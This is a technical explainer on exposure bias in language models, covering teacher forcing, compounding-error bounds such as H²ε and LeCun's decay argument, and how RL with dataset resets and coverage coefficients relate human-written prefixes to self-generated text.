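# Exposure bias and transfer from human-written prefixes to self-generated text

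## Human-written prefixes, self-generated prefixes and the gap between them

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus any part of the answer that already exists, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the prefix. This repeats until the routine draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

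In most training, the answer part of the prefix comes from a person, but in use the model writes it. Exposure bias is the extra error that a model makes on prefixes it wrote itself, compared with prefixes from its training source. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how large this error is and whether it grows as answers get longer. This matters in practice because some training methods have a model finish a partial human-written answer, while in use the model must start from the prompt alone.

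### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system through rewards for the results of its choices. An RL task consists of the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, the transitions between states, and the rewards. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as an RL task in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished answer receives a score. The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on the prefix. *H* is the answer's length in tokens.

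Text generation differs from most RL problems in its transitions. Appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, whereas a robot that pushes a cup cannot know exactly where the cup will land, and nobody can put the robot and cup back precisely as they were a second earlier. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, call the transitions in text generation "simple, known, and deterministic". They conclude that one can put a model in any state by feeding it the partial answer and letting it continue from there, which they call a reset.

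Because a prefix contains its whole history, a model cannot remove a wrong token it has written. It can only write a correction afterwards, and the wrong token stays in every later prefix.

Any writer, whether a person, a dataset or a model, produces some prefixes often and others hardly ever. The prefix distribution records how often: d_human for people, d_model for the model. For a model it follows from the policy by multiplication. The chance of a particular 100-token opening is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on through all hundred. Small differences between writers therefore become large ones. Suppose a model gives every token of some human-written passage nine-tenths of the probability that the human writer would give it. Over 100 tokens the factor is 0.9^100, and the model is less than one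 thirty-thousandth as likely as the person to produce that exact passage. This does no harm by itself, since there are a great many acceptable passages and the model may handle its own as well as it handles the person's. (A new passage by a person is also text that the model has never met. The dispute is over whether the model's own text is unfamiliar in some worse way.)

### Who writes the prefix and who writes the rest

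Teacher forcing is the standard way to train on existing text. At each position the model sees the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier, and predicts the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Supervised fine-tuning applies teacher forcing to prompts with reference answers, and the resulting model is the usual starting point for RL. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning, the kind of imitation learning in which a system copies an expert's recorded action in each recorded state, and uses this equivalence to apply results from imitation learning to text.

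RL needs a score for the finished answer. For many maths problems, a program can check the result and supply the score. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) gives this score to the last token of the answer and zero to every earlier token. A program cannot check a summary or a piece of advice in this way, so developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. In the widely used version that Chang and colleagues describe, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a preference about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

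Because the reward comes only at the end, RL also needs some measure of how promising an unfinished answer is. The value of a prefix is the expected later reward if a given policy continues from it. Chen and colleagues estimate it by fixing a prefix, letting the model finish it 20 times, and averaging the final rewards. If 13 of the 20 attempts succeed, the value is 0.65. The value depends on both the prefix and the policy. Half a proof by a good mathematician may have a high value if she finishes it and almost none if a small model does.

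The value estimates that RL systems learn can be poor. Chen and colleagues tested the value estimator of PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on about 5,000 partial solutions to maths problems that it had not trained on. Its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for a baseline that gave every prefix of a problem the same value, the average reward of all attempts at that problem. A rollout is one run of the model from a prefix to the end. It gives a direct but noisy sample of that prefix's value, which is part of the appeal of resets.

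These pieces combine into four regimes.

| Regime | Who wrote the answer so far | Who writes the continuation | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | A person, or another training source, at every step | The same source; the model only predicts each next token | The probability it gave to the source's token |
| RL from the bare prompt | The model | The model | The reward for the finished answer |
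| RL with dataset resets | The dataset up to the reset point, the model after it | The model | The reward for the finished answer |
| Deployment | The model | The model | Nothing |

Reset training and teacher forcing both give the model human text, but in reset training the model writes its own continuation from the reset point. In their summarisation experiments, Chang and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens. Suppose a rollout there starts after token 20 of a human-written summary. The model writes token 21 and everything after it, so when it chooses token 40, its prefix holds 20 human tokens and 19 of its own. The reward model scores the result, and the token that the person wrote in position 21 is not used. Under teacher forcing, the model would see 39 human tokens at position 40, and its loss would depend on how well it predicted the person's fortieth. A model in reset training therefore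 practises on its own text, but it may lack practice on its own openings.

The reset proportion β is the share of rollouts that start from a dataset prefix rather than the bare prompt, so β = 0 is ordinary RL. The distribution of starting prefixes is called the reset distribution, μ, and the prefixes need not be human-written. Chang and colleagues draw the dataset from a supervised fine-tuned model in their theoretical analysis but use human references in their summarisation experiments. The method in *OPTS-TTPO* restarts the model from partial answers it has just sampled. A paper's finding that resets work may therefore not be about human-written prefixes.

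### Exposure bias, defined and computed

The cleanest definition comes from work on distillation, the training of a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, take the loss at a prefix to be the distance between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's. They average this loss twice, over two prefix distributions:

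exposure bias = (average loss over d_model) − (average loss over d_train)

Here d_train is the prefix distribution of the training source, in this case the teacher. The two terms use the same model and loss function and differ only in how they weight the prefixes.

Suppose an answer to a question can open in one of two ways, A or B. The training source opens with A 90 per cent of the time, and the model does so 70 per cent of the time. The model's loss is 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B, which was rare in training.

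- Average loss on training-source prefixes: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17
- Average loss on the model's own prefixes: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31
- Exposure bias: 0.31 − 0.17 = 0.14

The 0.14 is also 0.2 × 0.7, where 0.2 is how much more often the model visits B than the source does, and 0.7 is how much higher its loss is after B. If either difference were zero, the bias would be zero too. A model's text can therefore differ greatly from human text without exposure bias, provided the model does equally well on the prefixes it generates.

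The bias can even be negative. If the loss after B were 0.05, as might happen if B led to dull text that is easy to predict, the average loss would be 0.085 on the model's own prefixes and 0.095 on the source's. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) allows for negative values in its own measure and interprets them as a sign that exposure bias persists, because the student still does worse on the teacher's prefixes. That interpretation is a stretch, because although a negative value does show that the model still performs differently on the two kinds of prefix, the worry in 2015 was that models would do worse on their own prefixes.

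Papers report the comparison in different ways. Wang and colleagues give the difference, 0.14 in the example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, give the ratio of the two averages, here 1.82. Arora and colleagues give the excess as a percentage, here about 82 per cent, though they sum the losses over a whole sequence first. The choice affects the conclusion, because when the training loss is tiny, the same gap looks large as a percentage and small as a difference.

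Experimenters can't directly observe a person's next-token probabilities, especially after a model-written prefix that no person would have written. When the formula requires these probabilities, they use a second model's instead, as Arora and colleagues do with a fine-tuned GPT-2.

It follows from the definition that a model's loss in use equals its training loss plus its exposure bias, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on a 7-billion-parameter teacher and mixed sampled teacher tokens into the usual full-probability targets, the student matched the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes but did better on benchmarks. They attribute the gain to a fall in exposure bias that outweighed the worse fit. They also point out that loss does not measure how much damage an error does. A plus sign in place of a minus can ruin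 the rest of a derivation, while "great" in place of "excellent" usually changes nothing.

### Where the term came from

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Samy Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google described exposure bias before it had that name. Their recurrent neural networks produced captions, parse trees and speech labels one item at a time. In training, each network received the true previous token, but in use it received its own. Bengio and colleagues worried that an early mistake could lead a network into a region it had never encountered in training, where it would make further mistakes.

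In a speech experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network trained only on true labels had an error rate of 15.0 per cent when given the true previous label and 46.0 per cent when it had to decode from its own output. The two figures come from different data (a validation set and a test set). Speech labels also repeat over several frames, so, as the researchers suggest, a network can rely heavily on the previous label and fail when that label is wrong. Ordinary prose has less of this redundancy, so the size of the jump probably does not carry over to it.

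Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and claimed that errors made during generation "will quickly accumulate". They considered sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words, far shorter than the answers models write today. They proposed training the model on its own output with RL, with a reward at the end for overlap with a reference text. RL from the bare prompt was thus introduced to text generation partly to fix the problems of teacher forcing. Dataset resets partly reverse this change by starting RL from human-written prefixes. Other early remedies, such as scheduled sampling, mixed true and generated tokens in the training prefix. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes scheduled sampling as "symptomatic treatment".

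### Three questions and three views

The early papers ran together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Is there a gap, that is, does the model do worse on its own prefixes than on those of its training source?
2. Does the gap grow with length?
3. Does training on one kind of prefix still give good behaviour from the bare prompt?

If the gap is the same at every position, total excess error grows in proportion to the answer's length, *H*, so an answer ten times as long has ten times the excess error. If the gap grows in proportion to position, the longer answer has about a hundred times as much. An earlier draft of He and colleagues' paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, explicitly separates the constant gap from the growing one and tests each one.

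The question about training concerns reward more than loss. If RL always restarts a model just after the decisive step of a human proof, the model may become excellent at finishing such proofs without ever practising finding that step, and measurements of its next-token loss may not reveal this. A model may also have a measurable gap between human-written and self-generated prefixes that doesn't hurt its performance, because the tokens it gets wrong are ones where several choices would work. He and colleagues similarly distinguish whether exposure bias is serious for teacher forcing from whether other training methods produce better text.

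The literature takes three main views of this gap. Arora and colleagues argue that each mistake makes the next prefix less familiar and the next mistake more likely. On their account, error grows faster than linearly with length, and quadratically in the worst case. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) takes the same position for models that learn from a teacher's reasoning. He and colleagues argue that the distortion is small and does not build up along the text, possibly because models recover from damaged prefixes. Chang and colleagues argue that coverage is what matters, since RL that starts from dataset prefixes can match any policy whose own prefixes appear often enough in the dataset.

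## The case that errors build up along the sequence

The idea that errors accumulate comes from research on training machines to drive. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described a small neural network that steered a vehicle after training on camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles. Chiang and Chen trace exposure bias back to his paper in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (2021).

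*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives a simpler case, in which a program learns to drive in a video game from screenshots and a person's steering. The program predicts the steering well, and nearly as well on held-out screenshots, so neither a weak model nor overfitting explains why it fails three or four times a lap when it drives by itself. More recordings of good driving do not fix this. Once the program steers slightly wrong, the car leaves the middle of the road, the screen shows a view that is rare in the recordings, and the program's next choice is worse.

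### Teacher forcing as behaviour cloning

The video-game driver learned by behaviour cloning, which treats every recorded pair of state and expert action as a separate exercise. The quantity to minimise is

Σ (t = 1 to *H*) average of loss(s_t), with s_t drawn from d_human

This sum becomes the teacher-forcing loss when prefixes are the states, next tokens are the actions, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's token. Arora and colleagues replace the negative log-probability with the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability and the model's. The total changes by a term that depends only on the expert, so training produces the same model, but a perfect copy of the expert now has zero loss.

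The prefixes in this sum all come from d_human, so the training loss does not measure how well the model does on prefixes from d_model.

### From one mistake to *H*²ε

Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the error caused by this blind spot can grow with the square of the sequence length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restated the result compactly in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011).

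The derivation is easiest when the expert has only one correct token at each prefix. A wrong token has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0. Let ε_t be the probability that the model picks a wrong token at position *t* when the prefix is the expert's, and let ε be the average of ε_t over all *H* positions, which is the error rate under teacher forcing.

1. Until its first mistake, the model has written exactly what the expert would have written. Its prefix is therefore an expert prefix, and the chance that the first mistake falls at position *t* is at most ε_t.
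2. After that mistake the prefix is one that the expert never produces. Training has placed no constraint on the model there, so in the worst case every token from *t* to the end is wrong. That costs *H* − *t* + 1, which is at most *H*.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most the sum of ε_t × *H* over all positions.
4. The ε_t add up to *H*ε, because ε is their average. The total is at most *H* × *H*ε = *H*²ε.

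If a model gets a fraction ε of tokens wrong under teacher forcing, and its mistakes don't affect later tokens, it would make *H*ε mistakes on average in an answer of *H* tokens. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the average could be as high as *H*²ε. A model that is 99.9 per cent accurate under teacher forcing (ε = 0.001) could therefore average anywhere from 0.5 mistakes in a 500-token answer to 250, which is half the tokens.

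The total reaches 250 only if all the error is at the first token. If ε_t is the same at every position, the costs in step 2 add up to about 125, because late mistakes affect few remaining tokens. Suppose the prompts call for answers in French and the model opens in English half the time. After a French opening it continues in perfect French, and after an English one it continues in English. On human-written French answers, it errs only at the first token, where it is wrong half the time, so its average accuracy over 500 tokens is 99.9 per cent. When it generates its own answers, half of them are wrong from beginning to end. Ross and Bagnell's worst case has the same arithmetic. With probability *H*ε the learner incurs the maximum cost, *H*, and otherwise it incurs the same cost as the expert.

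A case that needs no unlucky opening comes from Kääriäinen, whose 2006 formula Ross and colleagues reproduce. The expected number of mistakes is

*H*/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*H*+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

which is about 92 for *H* = 500 and ε = 0.001. The formula fits any answer that keeps a two-valued running state. Suppose a model reads 500 binary digits and, after each one, writes whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It needs only its previous entry and the new digit. One slip reverses every later entry until a second slip happens to reverse them back. With the true previous entry supplied, the model gets half an entry wrong per 500. With its own entries, it gets 92 wrong. It applies the rule equally well in both cases, so the damage here does not come from unfamiliar prefixes. It comes from a correct rule working on a wrong entry.

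Ordinary prose differs from these examples because a writer usually has several acceptable next words. If a person writes "big" and "large" equally often and the model splits them 60 to 40, the loss that Arora and colleagues use is only 0.02, but the person and the model must choose different words at least 10 per cent of the time. Arora and colleagues assume that the loss is at least as large as the mistake rate. This holds when there is one right token but can fail when there are several, although many of the disagreements are then harmless. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write only that behaviour cloning "is thought to" carry the quadratic penalty, and argue that training with log loss can avoid a penalty for length.

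### How much one mistake costs

Ross and colleagues let *u* be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over right after it. A policy that makes mistakes at rate ε in the states it reaches itself has an excess cost of at most *u* *H*ε. If a competent writer would need about 20 tokens to notice and correct a wrong sign in a derivation, *u* is about 20, and the excess cost in the running example is at most 10 tokens instead of 250.

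That guarantee requires a low error rate on the states the policy itself reaches, but behaviour cloning controls the error rate only on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues address this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy acts, the expert labels every state the policy reached with the right action, the trainer adds these pairs to the data and retrains the policy, and the cycle repeats. Bagnell reports that in the driving game, DAgger cut failures to nearly zero per lap, while the ordinary learner failed three or four times per lap with the same number of expert examples.

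For text, a person would have to read the model's unfinished answers and supply the next token at each point. Chiang and Chen consider this generally infeasible. The view that errors accumulate is therefore strongest where an error could in principle be corrected but the training text has few examples of such corrections, as when a model makes a kind of mistake that people seldom make in print.

### LeCun's decay argument

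Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a starker claim. In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) writes that autoregressive language models, which produce one token after another from their own earlier output, "are doomed". He takes *e* to be the probability that any one token leads out of the set of correct answers. An answer of *H* tokens (he writes *n*) is then correct with probability

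P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*H*

With *e* = 0.01 and *H* = 500, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 0.7 per cent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that half the answers are still correct at about 70 tokens when *e* = 0.01 and at about 700 when *e* = 0.001, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows answers only ten times as long at the same chance of being correct. In an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun grants that fine-tuning might cover about 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but he thinks training covers only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

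The formula gives the chance that an answer contains no mistakes, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound limits the expected number of mistakes. The two are comparable if every token after the first mistake counts as wrong. For *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 500, the expected number of wrong tokens under LeCun's premises is then about 107, which is between 0.5 and 250.

The formula also holds for a model with no exposure bias, because the decay comes from mistakes being permanent. The same curve would describe a person who made one uncorrectable slip per hundred words, or a model trained entirely on its own text. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* adds that mistakes also produce unfamiliar prefixes, and gives an example from chess. A model annotating a game may write that a queen has been captured when it has not. That mistake does not appear in chess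 books, so the model must continue from a kind of text it has hardly seen, and it does so as if the capture were real.

Miranda names three assumptions behind the formula, which matter to very different degrees: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

Dropping the assumption that every token has the same error rate does not improve the chance of a flawless answer if the average rate stays the same. Suppose the average is 1 per cent over 500 tokens, but all the errors fall on 45 tokens, each with an 11 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance of a flawless answer is then 0.5 per cent, slightly lower than if every token had a 1 per cent error rate.

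The independence assumption matters far more, and LeCun himself calls it "very strong" in the interview. Prompts differ in difficulty, so errors cluster in the hard ones. If a model never errs on half of its prompts and errs on 2 per cent of tokens in the other half, its average error rate is 1 per cent. Half of its 500-token answers then contain no errors, whereas the formula gives 0.7 per cent.

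If a model can repair its errors, accuracy need not keep falling as answers get longer. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking a correct answer off track and a 5 per cent chance of bringing a derailed one back. The share of answers on track then settles at about 83 per cent, however long the answers get. One participant in the forum debate makes this point about models that write out their reasoning, since such a model can write a wrong result and then correct it. Miranda proposes fitting curves with and without repair to success rates at different lengths in systems that work with an automatic checker, but reports no results.

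LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs and still argues that AI needs new paradigms. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he chose a different approach mainly because real-world sensor data is messier and harder to predict than language.

### The reply from key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a single error rate averages over two very different kinds of token. Key tokens depend on distant context or on general knowledge: factual claims, logical operators, changes of topic. Local grammar and the preceding words largely settle the rest, and the error rate on these falls towards zero as context grows. With *k* key tokens, they write

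P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^*k* × (1 − e_non)^(*H* − *k*)

Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. A model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those tokens correlated closely with its results on later tasks, at about −0.96, while its perplexity on the other 91 per cent hardly correlated with them.

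How much this helps depends on how *k* grows. The table shows the chance that a 500-token answer with 45 key tokens is correct, assuming an error rate of 1 per cent on key tokens and zero on the rest.

| Growth of key tokens with length | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 9 per cent of the answer | 64% | 1% |
| With the square root of length | 64% | 24% |
| With the logarithm of length | 64% | 54% |
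| Never more than 45 | 64% | 64% |

In the first row, the decay is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on the hypothesis that *k* grows more slowly than length. The figure they cite is a share of tokens, and if that share is stable, *k* grows in proportion to length, as in the first row. Their support for slower growth is indirect and includes, for instance, a system that compresses 99 per cent of its context and loses under 1.5 per cent in accuracy.

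They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9 per cent figure also describes human-written text, so it does not show where a model's mistakes fall when it continues its own text.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Sampling several answers to a maths problem and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Uniform error could produce this gain, although they claim it could not. If 40 per cent of sampled answers are right and the wrong ones scatter over many different numbers, the right answer is still the most common.

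Arbuzov and colleagues concede much of what LeCun says about whether models can recover from errors. They expect a model that gets a key token wrong to continue fluently from that mistake. They argue that such errors are rarer than in LeCun's account, but not that models recover from them.

### Whether the bound describes text

*H*²ε is an upper limit. Some tasks come close to it, but its derivation does not establish where essays, summaries or mathematical proofs fall between *H*ε and *H*²ε. Chiang and Chen add that growth rates matter only over long sequences, while tasks such as translation and image captioning have short outputs. They say it is unclear how meaningful the quadratic rate is for text.

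Defenders of the bound can answer that outputs have grown longer. Arbuzov and colleagues, who reject the decay argument, describe models that stay coherent over thousands of tokens. Bagnell has a better answer. He recommends reading the length in the bound as the stretch over which one mistake can still do harm, which may be much shorter than the number of decisions. That stretch may be one item in a list of unrelated facts, or everything that follows the mistake in a proof. On this reading, the bound allows errors to grow quadratically up to that length and roughly linearly beyond it, so both sides may be right about different kinds of text.

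Chiang and Chen's own experiments also give the accumulation view some support. They prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the first 50 tokens of real web passages and had it continue by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. About 93 per cent of the continuations fell into a loop of repeated words. They reasoned that if exposure bias caused the loops, the text before each loop should already contain mistakes, and those mistakes should have pushed the model into internal states unlike those that real text produces.

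A few judges compared 50 pairs of real and generated passages, cut off before the generated text began to loop, and picked out the generated one 78 per cent of the time. The researchers also counted how many internal states from real text lay close to each state from generated text. Under greedy decoding, this count dropped quickly with position in the sequence, but it was a reliable signal only in the model's middle layers and at one large search radius.

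Each repetition in a loop also made the next one more likely, which is the mechanism that the accumulation view describes. Chiang and Chen placed a sentence after an unrelated passage one, two or three times and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation copied it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ordinary opening sentences of articles, the average score was 0.15 after one copy, 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For sentences taken from GPT-2's own loops, it was 0.45, 0.68 and 0.89.

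They conclude that exposure bias is probably a partial cause of the loops. When GPT-2 sampled tokens according to their probabilities, loops appeared in under 1 per cent of continuations, and the internal states stayed close to those of real text. Greedy decoding also departs from how people write, since even a model that perfectly matched human next-word probabilities would produce odd text if it always chose the most likely word. The experiment therefore shows that errors can build up in a language model, but under a decoding rule that makes this easy.

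### What a measurement could refute

No single success rate can refute the decay argument. If a model gets 80 per cent of its 5,000-token answers right, a defender can say that *e* is about one in 22,000. A test of the argument therefore has to compare different lengths or positions.

If errors accumulate, exposure bias should grow with position in the sequence. Arora and colleagues predict that total error, divided by the average error per token on human prefixes, should grow faster than length, and they report near-quadratic growth for GPT-2. If exposure bias were instead the same at every position, that would refute the claim that errors build on one another. Damaging a prefix tests the claim more directly. If an experimenter inserts a few wrong tokens into a human passage and the model's loss returns to normal within ten tokens, one mistake does not spoil the rest of the answer, and the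 worst case in Ross and Bagnell's proof does not arise there.

Under LeCun's formula, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as answers get longer. If the measured curve flattens, either errors are clustering in hard prompts or the model is repairing them. Testing this requires tasks in which extra length does not make each step harder, such as the odd-or-even tally. Long real tasks tend to be harder at every step, so their success rates would fall anyway.

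The driving game suggests a way to compare training methods. With the same amount of expert data, a model that receives corrections on its own prefixes should outperform one that sees only expert prefixes, and its lead should grow as sequences get longer. If the model trained only on expert prefixes did equally well at every length, the bound would still be true, but it would give no reason to change how people train language models.

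## The case that human prefixes are enough when they cover good behaviour

DAgger trains a learner on the states it reaches by itself, whereas RL with dataset resets starts the learner from prefixes in a dataset. Since 2002, theorists have proved several versions of the claim that a learner trained with such resets can do nearly as well from the bare prompt as any policy whose prefixes appear often enough among the resets, although we might expect it to do badly there if errors build on one another. They call the policy they compare the learner with the comparator.

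The claim is not obvious even if unfamiliar text causes no problems. If a policy could choose the best token after every possible prefix, it would not matter where its training began. Real policies have to trade off performance after some prefixes against performance after others, and Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the best compromise for an artificial set of starting states may do poorly from the real start.

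### Splitting the gap one token at a time

Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives when the answer is finished. From the bare prompt the comparator earns 0.90 on average and the learner earns 0.50. Now let the comparator write the first few tokens and the learner write the rest. For answers of three tokens, the average rewards might be:

| Tokens the comparator writes | Tokens the learner writes | Average reward |
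|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 3 | None | 0.90 |

The 0.40 gap is the sum of the increases from row to row, 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.05. Only the writer of token 2 changes between the second and third rows, so the 0.25 is the average gain from replacing the learner's next token with the comparator's after a prefix the comparator wrote. The learner finishes the answer in both cases.

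The same holds for any length. Write Q(x, a) for the expected reward if token a follows prefix x and the learner then continues by itself. Then

gap = Σ (h = 1 to *H*) average of [Q(x, comparator's token) − Q(x, learner's token)], with x drawn from the comparator's prefixes just before token h

This equation is the performance-difference lemma. Kakade and Langford proved it for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less, and Chang and colleagues proved it for tasks of fixed length. It holds exactly, however different the two policies are.

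One can also build the table the other way round, with the learner writing the opening and the comparator finishing. The gap is then a sum over the learner's prefixes, and each term is the drop in quality from one learner token if the comparator takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues' *u* is the largest such drop. Like DAgger, this form requires an expert who can continue the learner's unfinished answers. The form in the table requires good prefixes, which a dataset can supply, and continuations by the learner, which take only computing time.

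### From the comparator's prefixes to the reset distribution

A dataset supplies prefixes according to the reset distribution, μ, which rarely matches the comparator's proportions exactly. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) give a short argument relating the two for a classic algorithm described in the next pages.

1. Call the regret at a prefix the amount by which the expected reward would rise if the learner swapped its next token for the best one and then carried on in its own way. The comparator's token cannot beat the best token, so the gap is at most the sum of the average regrets on the comparator's prefixes.
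2. Let C be the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the comparator visits a prefix and how often μ supplies it. No prefix then has more than C times as much weight under the comparator as under μ, and the average regret on the comparator's prefixes is at most C times the average on μ.
3. Suppose training brings the average regret on μ down to ε at every step. Each of the *H* terms is then at most Cε, so

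gap ≤ *H* · C · ε

For *H* = 50, C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.2. If the comparator earns 0.9 from the bare prompt, the learner earns at least 0.7.

Step 1 must compare the learner with the best token, even though the comparator may not choose it, because step 2 fails otherwise. Suppose μ supplies two prefixes, x and y, equally often, while the comparator only ever writes x. At x the comparator's token is better than the learner's by 0.3, and at y it is worse by 0.3. The average difference on μ is zero, yet the learner loses 0.3 at the only prefix the comparator writes. Regret against the best token is never negative, so gains at one prefix cannot cancel losses at another. Using it requires policy completeness, which means the policy class must contain a single policy that takes the best next action at all these prefixes.

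If a quarter of the dataset's answers to a prompt are correct, and the comparator writes only those answers, in the same proportions, then the coverage coefficient C is 4. The comparator writes a prefix of any length at most four times as often as the dataset does, and it reaches that limit when every dataset answer beginning with the prefix is correct. If one answer in a hundred is correct, C is 100.

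This bound and Ross and Bagnell's are both proportional to *H* when put on the same scale. The extra factor of *H* in their *H*² comes from letting total cost reach *H*, whereas the reward here never exceeds 1, so the comparison doesn't show that resets remove a factor of length. The bounds differ in what ε measures. In theirs it is how often the learner departs from the expert, while here it is lost reward, including the results of everything the learner writes later, so harmless departures add nothing to it. Because the bound still grows with length, the same guarantee of 0.2 for answers of 5,000 tokens needs an ε a hundred times smaller.

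### Why the learner's own prefixes drop out

The bound does not include the learner's own prefix distribution, d_model, even though all the prefixes the learner meets in use come from it. This is because the learner writes its own continuation in every rollout, so Q already accounts for the effects of any later mistakes.

Suppose people begin 90 per cent of their proofs of some kind by contradiction and the rest directly. The learner completes 20 per cent of the proofs that begin by contradiction and 60 per cent of those that begin directly. Teacher forcing trains it to open as people do, which gives it a success rate of 24 per cent. In rollouts from the bare prompt, the average reward is 0.2 after opening by contradiction and 0.6 after opening directly, so RL moves the learner towards the direct opening and a success rate near 60 per cent. The learner succeeds more often because it now rarely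 begins by contradiction, though it is no better at such proofs than before.

The same thing happens in the middle of an answer. If the learner starts after 20 human tokens and writes a wrong sign as token 21, it then continues badly from a prefix unlike any in the dataset. No reset starts from that prefix, but the low final reward still penalizes token 21, which the learner chose at a prefix that μ supplies. Training can reduce the regret at the human prefix by teaching the learner either to recover from the wrong sign or not to write it. A learner may therefore have a large exposure bias, measured by next-token loss on its own text, and still earn almost as much reward as the comparator.

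A learner's regret at a single prefix can be zero even when it does badly, because if it fails after every possible token, no token is better than any other. The sum avoids this problem because it also includes prefixes near the end of the comparator's answers. After 49 good tokens out of 50, a learner that picks the best last token does well, so picking a bad one counts as regret. Once the learner finishes well from there, its regret one token earlier becomes informative, and so on back to the prompt.

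### The bare prompt must be among the resets

The first term of the sum is for the first token, whose prefix is the bare prompt. The comparator always starts from the bare prompt, so if no rollout does, the coverage coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee.

This can make a large difference in practice. Suppose people always open an answer with A, every reset comes after at least one human token, and the learner continues perfectly from A. From the bare prompt, it opens with B half the time and then fails. Its regret is zero on every prefix it has practised from, but it loses half the reward in use.

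In the algorithm that Chang and colleagues analyse, the reset point is equally likely to be any step, so with 53-token answers about one rollout in 53 starts from the bare prompt. But the code they published for their experiments always forces the first token to match the reference when the reset proportion β is 1 and the reference has at least two tokens, so the model never chooses its own first token in training.

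Kakade and Langford also suggested mixing the real starting states into μ, for a slightly different reason. An update that improves the policy's results on μ may not improve its results from the real start, and giving the real start some weight makes it possible to improve both. They expected the mixture to change the quality of the final policy only slightly, but they did not prove this.

### Conservative policy iteration

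Kakade and Langford wanted a way to learn when random trial and error almost never succeeds. In their example, a learner tries to reach the right-hand end of a line of 50 positions, but two of its three actions move it left. If it starts at the left-hand end and acts at random, it needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal, and until then it has no information about which actions are better. They proposed restarting the learner from a distribution μ that covers positions all along the line, so that it sometimes starts near the goal. Similarly, a language model might never complete a long derivation by sampling from the beginning, but be able to complete it when it starts ten tokens from the end.

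Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats four steps.

1. Find a new policy whose actions look better on average than the current policy's, in the states that the current policy visits after a restart from μ.
2. Estimate that average gain from further restarts.
3. Stop if the gain is too small.
4. Otherwise mix the policies. At each step the learner follows the new policy with a small probability α and the current one with probability 1 − α.

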